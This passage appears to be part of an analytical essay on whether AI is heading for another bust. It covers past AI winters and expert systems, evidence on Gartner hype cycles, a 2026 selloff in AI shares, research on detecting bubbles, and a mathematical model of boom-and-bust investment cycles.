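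Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold, disputed ideas, went through impressive prototypes and reached the market through start-ups with university connections. The database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world. He thinks expert system companies failed mainly because most customers couldn't develop the skills to use the product. A field can have this kind of product problem even when it has plenty of other ideas.

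### Plenty of ideas and little money

AI had plenty of other ideas. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after peaking in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. Grants became harder to get, and nobody wanted to fund start-ups. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was told to keep "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Yet Haigh thinks the field became more interesting once people stopped caring about it, because the loss of faith in hand-written rules made room for other approaches.

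Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which revise degrees of belief as new evidence comes in. Rodney Brooks built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings instead of planning every move, and by the early 2000s his company had sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners. Other researchers bred programs by keeping the best performers and recombining their parts. Backpropagation's revival, convolutional networks and LSTM also date from the 1980s and 1990s.

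| Year | Money and interest | Ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Attendance at AI conferences peaks | Backpropagation becomes widely known |
| 1987 | Lisp machine business collapses; DARPA drops its self-driving vehicle | A new conference on neural networks begins |
| 1988 | Federal AI spending still rising | Pearl's book on Bayesian networks |
| 1989 | DEC has 59 staff maintaining expert systems | Convolutional networks; Q-learning |
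| 1991–96 | DARPA's information sciences budget falls 37 percent | Statistical methods take over language research |
| 1997 | Attendance still low | LSTM |

This fits poorly with the claim that the supply of ideas decides whether a boom lasts. Researchers published several of the foundations of today's AI in the eleven years after 1986, while investors and funders were losing interest. The main weakness of expert systems was that people had to write every rule by hand. The solution was to let programs learn from examples, and a good method for doing that was published the year attendance peaked.

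Some of the slump was only a change of name, and funding for anything called AI probably fell further than funding for the work itself. Neural network researchers avoided the AI label and went to their own conference, which by the 2010s had grown much larger than the main American AI meeting. Companies kept selling rule-based software as "business logic". American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, though looser rules on patenting algorithms account for part of the rise.

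Those who blame a lack of ideas can answer that these ideas couldn't yet make enough money to cover their costs. Neural networks still lacked the data and chips they needed, and reading cheques was far too small a business to replace the expert systems industry. In 1984 IBM could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but its mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence.

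This reply is right about the facts, but it changes the claim to one about the supply of ideas ready to sell. That supply depends on the price of chips and the amount of data as much as on researchers. In the simple model of r useful ideas a year and a lag of L years, r was reasonably high in the late 1980s but L was long, so few ideas became ready to sell.

The claim also risks being circular. If the only sign that an idea is ready is that people pay for it, the claim can be used to explain any bust afterwards but not to predict one. To be useful, it needs a way to measure readiness in advance.

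For speech recognition, somebody could have predicted when computers would be fast enough. If a sentence takes five seconds to say and the Bakers' program needed an hour to decode it in about 1977, the computer had to become 720 times faster, which is nine and a half doublings. At one doubling every two years, that takes 19 years and gives 1996, a year before their product came out. The match is partly luck, because the product ran on a personal computer and knew 23,000 words instead of 1,000, and the software had improved too. But a funder who did this calculation in 1977 would have known that dictation was two decades away and that the method was probably sound. Nobody could have done it so easily for neural networks, because nobody knew how large they had to be.

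### Misjudging what is hard

Mitchell argues that the busts happened largely because people, including experts, misjudged which abilities are hard, not because ideas ran out. Chess and logic are hard for us, so a machine that manages them seems close to intelligent. Seeing, walking and following a conversation feel easy because we don't notice how much work our brains do. Each boom starts when a machine does something impressive. Researchers then promise too much because they underestimate the remaining problems, and funding is withdrawn when the supposedly easy parts don't work. Mitchell cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

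Her account fits both decades well. Lighthill found that robots struggled to tell everyday objects apart, while Dendral was doing well at chemistry. Expert systems failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists behind them relied on common sense they never thought to mention. Mitchell also blames flattering names, which lead people to assume a program called "UNDERSTAND" understands. The National Research Council similarly thought the term "expert systems" was one of the systems' biggest problems because it implied too much, and some users switched to "knowledge-based systems".

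Overpromising can't be the whole cause, though. Haigh notes that salespeople and researchers made extravagant predictions about computer graphics, databases and scientific computing in the same period, and the technology eventually surpassed the predictions. Those fields had something useful to sell in the meantime. AI before the 1980s had very little to sell, so it depended on a few government sponsors continuing to believe its promises.

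If people are bad at judging what is hard for machines, as Mitchell argues, sceptics will overestimate the difficulty just as enthusiasts underestimate it. Her own forecasts include an example. In mid-2021 she thought the cycle of AI springs and winters was likely to continue, and she listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest things for machines. ChatGPT came out the following year. Household robots, which she also mentioned, remain as difficult as she thought.

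### Is the hype cycle a regularity?

One boom followed by a slump and a revival is easy to draw as a Gartner curve, but few people have checked whether technologies generally follow the curve.

In December 2016, Michael Mullany, an investor at the venture capital firm Icon Ventures, published *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, a review of Gartner's charts. He concluded that their predictions had held up "not that well". According to *Worth Reading* (2020), a post on the networking blog ipSpace, his main findings were that many technologies simply died, others made progress when nobody was looking, and the charts missed some major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream.

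The Economist extended his work in August 2024, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It tracked breakthrough technologies through Gartner's charts, added its own calculations, and found that perhaps a fifth went from excitement through despondency to wide use. Six in ten of those that fell into the trough never came out.

If both figures describe the same set of technologies, the fifth that completed the cycle must be the four in ten that escaped after falling into the trough. That means about half of all technologies fell in, and roughly 30 percent stayed there. The other half never had a trough, and some of those succeeded quietly. Cloud computing, solar power and social media all spread without a general bust, according to The Economist, while carbon nanotubes and 3D printers for the home were briefly popular and then faded. Railways and the internet do fit the curve, which may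 be why it seems so natural.

These figures are rough. Ethan Mollick, of the University of Pennsylvania, told The Economist that it is hard to say anything definitive about "vibe-based data". The positions on the charts are Gartner's own judgements, so the test partly relies on what it is testing.

Tracking technologies by name can also mislead. A 1997 review estimated that more than 12,000 expert systems were in use, and the same kind of software spread further under other names, but anyone tracking the phrase "expert systems" would record a technology that died in the 1990s. Many technologies that seem stuck in the trough may also have spread under other names. Even so, the study is good evidence against the idea that a slump is a normal stage on the way to success.

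AI fits the curve badly. The Economist noted that it had been through several rounds of hype and despair without reaching the final stage. It also reported that the share of American firms using AI to produce goods and services had fallen from 5.4 percent early in 2024 to 5.1 percent, though this fall was short-lived. In the same month as the Economist article, Gartner (2024) announced that generative AI had passed its peak of inflated expectations.

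## Could investment crash while the technology advances?

According to the argument from old ideas, the technology will stall and the market will then crash. In the autumn of 2026, share prices fell without such a stall. The chipmaker Nvidia reached its highest ever share price on 6 October, and by 20 November it had lost 47.5 percent of its value, or more than $2.5 trillion, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. The Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 17.9 percent over the same weeks.

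The technology suffered no comparable fall and was breaking records in mathematics that same autumn. Nvidia's sales hadn't collapsed either. They were $115.8 billion for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026), and the company raised its forecast for 2027. Its shares still fell 14 percent in one day later that week.

Bomey lists other reasons for the fall. Credit was getting tighter, and investors doubted that companies could keep spending so much on AI. Nvidia also faced a scandal around its chief executive, Jensen Huang, followed by his exit, and Reuters reported that the American markets regulator was investigating its accounts. Voters in the midterm elections had backed moratoriums on new data centres. Bomey doesn't list a shortage of ideas as a cause, though explanations of a day's trading are often guesswork.

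The selling spread beyond Nvidia. Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) reported that shares fell in the chipmakers Intel, Micron and AMD, and in Caterpillar, which supplies power equipment to data centres. Microsoft and Meta, which investors had treated as safer during earlier scares, fell too. Prices rallied on Monday 23 November and dropped again the next day, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026).

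Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, first sold shares to the public at this time. On 19 November it raised about $81 billion, more than any company before it, at $83 a share. The price touched $115.10 that afternoon and closed at $88.91 the next day. By 4 December it was 45 percent above the offer price, or about $120, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN's *OpenAI营收增长显著放缓 GPT新模型失利拖累AI板块* (2026). The price had risen by about a third in two weeks, and it is hard to believe that the prospects of AI research improved as much in that time.

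This was a steep fall in share prices, but a market crash also requires investment to fall, and so far it hasn't. Nvidia still reported very strong demand for its chips, and investors had just put a record sum into Anthropic. Nvidia's fall alone also wouldn't settle the bet on whether the AI bubble will pop, which requires lasting falls at two other AI companies as well.

### A disappointing model

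OpenAI's troubles fit the old-ideas argument better. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended November with annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its target. Revenue had grown by half between the second and third quarters. Insiders blamed the weak debut of its newest model, GPT-6.2. When the news came out on 4 December, shares in Nvidia fell 8 percent and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, fell 12 percent.

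A disappointing model can hurt share prices quickly. But CFi.CN reports that some early testers disliked GPT-6.2 because they preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming, and that new models from Google and Amazon were also winning customers. OpenAI's sales could stall because its rivals had improved faster, even as AI as a whole advanced. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, adds that OpenAI responded by pointing to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses.

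Investors have also read too much into a single release before. Fortune (2025) reported that, in August 2025, OpenAI botched the launch of GPT-5, an MIT survey found that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, and a sell-off took $1 trillion off the value of America's largest companies. Almost all of AI's large gains on the FrontierMath problems came after that. Investors who sold because they thought the technology had peaked were wrong about that, even if they profited from selling.

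### How reasonable prices can collapse

The St. Louis Fed's *What Is an Economic Bubble?* (2026) defines a bubble as a situation in which the market price of something far exceeds its intrinsic value, and adds that people can find it hard to tell whether that is happening. Telling is harder than usual with AI, because most of the profits that would justify the prices are years away.

*European Central Bank Warns That AI Crash Is Looming* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises an analysis of AI shares that the bank's economists published on 17 August 2026. The economists offered two explanations for the high prices. In the "rational view", nobody knows how much AI will raise productivity, and a high price makes sense because shareholders can lose only what they paid but could gain far more. In the "behavioral view", investors are overconfident. The economists expected a correction in either case, but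 a faster and harsher one if overconfidence was the cause.

Prices can be rational and still be likely to fall. Suppose investors think a share has a one-in-ten chance of ending up worth $1,000 and will otherwise be worth $20. Ignoring interest, a fair price is $100 + $18 = $118. Nine times out of ten, the buyer will lose 83 percent of the money without having made a mistake. The price is also very sensitive to opinion. If investors decide that the chance is one in twenty, the fair price drops to $69, a fall of 42 percent. In this example, a modest change of opinion about an unlikely outcome is enough to cause a fall close to Nvidia's.

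Investors can lose money even when a technological breakthrough is real. The body that advises central banks, quoted in The Spectator Australia, found that earlier booms of this kind all began with a genuine technological advance and then attracted more capital than the eventual returns could justify. The sample shows that breakthroughs and busts often go together, but it includes only booms that ended badly, so it can't show how often a breakthrough leads to a bust.

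### Counting warnings in The Economist

Economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge have tried to detect bubbles from the way journalists write about markets. Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, report a 97 percent likelihood, as of September 2026, that AI is in a financial bubble, a result that made headlines. They tell leaders to prepare for a crash.

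*Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how a large language model searched about 796,000 articles from The Economist and selected some 468,000 that discussed financial markets in substance. The model scored each one for signs of speculation, such as worries about valuations or excitement among investors. The researchers fed the scores into three statistical models, which weighted them differently. According to *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, the articles ran from 1843 to 2013, and the researchers checked their index against 22 bubbles in ten countries, including the railway mania of the 1840s and the housing boom before 2008.

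Only one of the three models put the probability of an AI financial bubble at 97 percent. The other two put it at about 40 percent, which is still far above the historical average. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of model. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026) identifies the model with the highest estimate as a dynamic factor model, which assumes that one hidden quantity drives many measures at once. It also reports that this model gave 92 percent at the peak of the dot-com bubble in 2000.

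Wilkins also mistakenly gives 94 percent as the probability of a bubble before the dot-com crash. According to Techkoll, the figure means that the index is higher in a dot-com bubble month than in a normal month in 94 percent of comparisons. Across all 22 bubbles, the figure is 74 percent. Chance would give 50 percent, so the index distinguishes the dot-com bubble from normal months very well, but the average bubble only moderately well.

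The researchers also found that the financial press "cries wolf". CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026) reports that articles on average implied a 20 percent chance of a major crash within six months, when the true rate was 5.7 percent. The index therefore measures whether journalists are more worried than usual. CFi.CN says the index reduced the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next year by 11 percent. If a typical forecast was wrong by 20 percentage points, the index would cut that to about 18, which is useful but still leaves a large error.

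The 2026 reading also calls for caution because the archive ends in 2013, so that reading extends the index well beyond the articles the researchers used to build it. A language model may also have been trained on accounts of what happened after 1999, which could make it better at spotting old bubbles than new ones. The school published its article on 25 November, seven weeks after Nvidia's peak, so the September reading wasn't a public forecast.

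The title of the school's article also goes further than the study. Techkoll reports the researchers' warning that identifying a bubble is different from predicting when it will burst. The Intellectualist (2026), in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*, notes that none of the figures is the probability of an imminent crash. The figures also don't measure the technology. According to CFi.CN, the researchers think AI has enormous productive potential and that investors are still working out what it is worth.

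### Whether the money will run out

Gary Marcus listed the limits of deep learning in 2018. In a post of 13 November 2026, *The great Generative AI unraveling*, he also argued that generative AI companies sell similar products, which leads to price wars, while their costs stay high. Such a company can lose money even with millions of satisfied customers.

OpenAI has committed to spending far more than it earns. It lost $13.5 billion from operations last quarter, according to Landymore. CFi.CN's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to buy about $750 billion of computing power by the end of 2029. Spread evenly over roughly three years, that is about $240 billion a year, nearly five times its present revenue. Its $130 billion of cash would last just under three years at this year's rate of spending, but much less if it kept those promises without new funding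 or much higher sales. It was already struggling to close a $20 billion funding round.

The rest of the industry has also borrowed heavily. The Spectator Australia reports that five big technology companies are investing $1 trillion over 2025 and 2026, and that Morgan Stanley expected AI companies to sell $570 billion of bonds this year. The companies must pay interest on those bonds on schedule, however promising their next models are.

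The economist Paul Krugman thinks the crash has started. His *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026) compares AI shares to Wile E. Coyote, who runs off a cliff and falls only when he looks down. He says he is less confident than he was about the housing bubble twenty years ago, because AI is radically new and historical patterns may not apply. Owen Lamont, an academic who used to doubt that there was an AI bubble, now puts the chance that American shares are in one at 70 percent, according to CFi.CN.

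Optimists can point to revenue. Anthropic's was $17 billion in the third quarter and OpenAI's was $10 billion, though part of the difference comes from how the two companies count sales made through cloud providers. Anthropic also had an adjusted operating profit of 15 cents per dollar of revenue, while OpenAI lost $1.09. CFi.CN attributes Anthropic's success to business customers who build Claude into their daily work and then find it expensive to switch. That is a fair answer to Marcus's point about similar products, at least for programmers. Even OpenAI's annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

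The share of American businesses that report using AI has also kept rising, and is now about a quarter. But one profitable laboratory doesn't show that the whole industry's spending is sensible, and the AI100 panel judged that AI is "not yet paying its way". An investor deciding between the two sides would need to know what customers will pay in 2029 and what the chips will cost. The age of ideas such as backpropagation doesn't affect any of these calculations.

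Storm's working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking comes closer to joining the technical and financial arguments. It claims that the strategy of scaling "must fail" and that the bubble in data centres will pop. But its financial case is mostly that revenue will grow too slowly to pay for a planned $5 trillion of data centres, and that companies will borrow on a huge scale against chips that may be economically obsolete within two or three years. Such chips would lose their value largely because better ones had come out. The makers of Lisp machines failed for much the same reason, so technical progress can cause financial losses as easily as a stall can.

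### A model of boom and bust

It is also possible to get a bust in theory without anybody running out of ideas. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built a mathematical model of ten related technologies, each linked to five others on average. Every technology has a supply x, a demand y, an investment z and a market size u. These change over time as follows:

- Supply grows with investment and decays by itself: x′ = bz − dx.
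- Demand recovers towards the size of the market, and supply uses it up: y′ = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy.
- Investment grows with sales and decays: z′ = αxy − cz.
- The market grows, at a speed set by σ, when demand for the linked technologies outstrips demand for this one. Otherwise it stays the same.

The number α sets how strongly sales attract investment. If a product sells well, investment rises, and supply follows some time later. The extra supply satisfies demand faster than demand recovers, so sales fall, investors leave and supply shrinks. Demand then builds up again.

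With a single technology in a market of fixed size, this settles down if α is below about 0.005 and repeats as a regular cycle above that. Roman and Bertolotti also linked technologies in a network, with α at only 0.001. The network settled down when σ was also 0.001, but when they raised σ to 0.005, it went into irregular booms and busts, which generally got larger until demand collapsed to zero.

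Their formula for a single market suggests why. The critical value of α is inversely proportional to market size, so if a market grows fivefold, a fifth of the investment rate is enough to start the cycles. In the network, each technology's success enlarges its neighbours' markets, and with a high σ they soon become large enough for the cycles to start.

The booms are also unpredictable. Two runs of the model that began with a difference of 0.01 in demand soon looked nothing like each other. The gap grew by about 0.1 percent per unit of model time, so it doubled roughly every 700 units. If real markets behave like this, someone could correctly predict a bust but have no way of knowing when it would come.

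The model is far from real markets, though. Roman and Bertolotti chose its numbers to illustrate types of behaviour, not to match any industry, and used the same numbers for every technology. Their main evidence for the boom-and-bust pattern is that it resembles the pattern in 6.1 million transactions of NFTs (digital certificates of ownership that were traded heavily in 2021). The model has no share prices, debts or research laboratories. Its investors respond to current sales, whereas investors in AI have mostly been betting on future sales.

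Roman and Bertolotti's policy advice is also puzzling. They want governments to slow investment and help innovations spread between technologies, yet in their full model faster spreading helps cause the chaos. They partly answer this by recommending open standards that link many firms evenly, since networks with a few dominant hubs became unstable sooner.

The market size u matters to the argument from old ideas because it represents a technology's remaining potential and, by design, can never fall. Busts in the model therefore happen when unsatisfied customers run short, while the technology's potential is as large as ever or still growing.

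### What a crash would do to research

A crash could still slow the technology down. Laboratories that depend on investors' money would have to cut their budgets, buy fewer chips and run smaller experiments. Those owned by profitable companies such as Google would have more choice about whether to cut. The cuts might also be delayed, as they were after the crash of the late 1980s.

The chips that companies already own would soften the effect of a crash in investment. Suppose the industry has 100 units of computing power, loses 15 percent of its total each year as chips fail or are retired, and buys 100 new units a year. After one year it has 85 + 100 = 185 units, and after three years about 319. If a crash halves purchases from the start, it still has about 190 after three years, nearly twice what it started with. The table also shows what happens if purchases double every year or stop.

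| New units bought in each of the three years | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 400 | 185 | 357 | 704 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 185 | 257 | 319 |
| 50, 50, 50 | 135 | 165 | 190 |
| None | 85 | 72 | 61 |

The fleet would shrink in the first year only if purchases fell below 15 units, a cut of 85 percent. The result depends on how long chips last. If Storm is right that they become obsolete in two or three years, a loss of 40 percent a year might be more realistic. The fleet would then reach 218 units after three years with full purchases and 120 with half, so it would barely grow after a crash. But a chip that no longer earns a profit from customers may still be good enough for experiments, and bankrupt companies would presumably sell theirs cheaply.

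A crash would probably cut research computing by a larger percentage than total computing, because companies would serve customers first. Suppose that in the third year, serving customers takes 100 units with or without a crash. Research gets the remaining 219 units without a crash and 90 with one. The crash therefore reduces the total by 40 percent and research's portion by 59 percent. If research had 50 units at the start, it would still have more than before.

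Compute in the largest training runs has recently grown fivefold a year, a rate that would produce a 125-fold increase in three years. If the total computing fleet only doubled in that time, companies couldn't sustain that growth for long, even by devoting more and more of the fleet to a single run. Scaling would slow a great deal, and AI would depend more on new ideas just when laboratories had less compute to test them.

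### The internet after 2000

The dot-com crash is the obvious precedent for a technology spreading despite a market crash. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, but in Pew's surveys the share of American adults using the internet rose from about half in 2000 to about two-thirds in 2005.

The profits came later, and often to different companies. EconoFact calls this kind of ending a "profitability bust", in which the economic gains are real but investors can't turn enough of them into profits to justify what they spent. Many of the companies that went bankrupt had high valuations but little profit. In the following decade Google learned to make money from advertising, and so did Facebook, which didn't exist when the bubble burst. Microsoft continued to prosper by charging for office software.

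Patient investors in the whole sector did well. Cambridge Judge Business School cites the *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, which found that American technology shares returned 14.1 percent a year over 29 years, against 10.0 percent for the whole market. A dollar would have grown to about $46 instead of $16. Even somebody who bought in March 2000 would now be ahead of the market, though they'd have needed to hold a sector-wide fund through the crash, rather than shares in a company that went bankrupt.

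Linda Yueh of London Business School draws the same parallel in the school's *AI*. She argues that online shopping reshaped the economy, but only once the infrastructure had caught up, and that AI may follow the same path.

There are two reasons to expect a crash to hurt AI more than the dot-com crash hurt the internet. First, telecoms companies had buried far more optical fibre than anybody needed in 2000, and it stayed useful for decades, so later firms inherited cheap capacity. Data centre buildings and their power connections may last as long, but the chips inside won't. Second, the internet mostly needed people to join it, whereas better AI has so far needed larger training runs, which need funding every year. The dot-com record is therefore good evidence that people would keep using AI after a crash, but much weaker evidence that AI would keep improving at its present speed.
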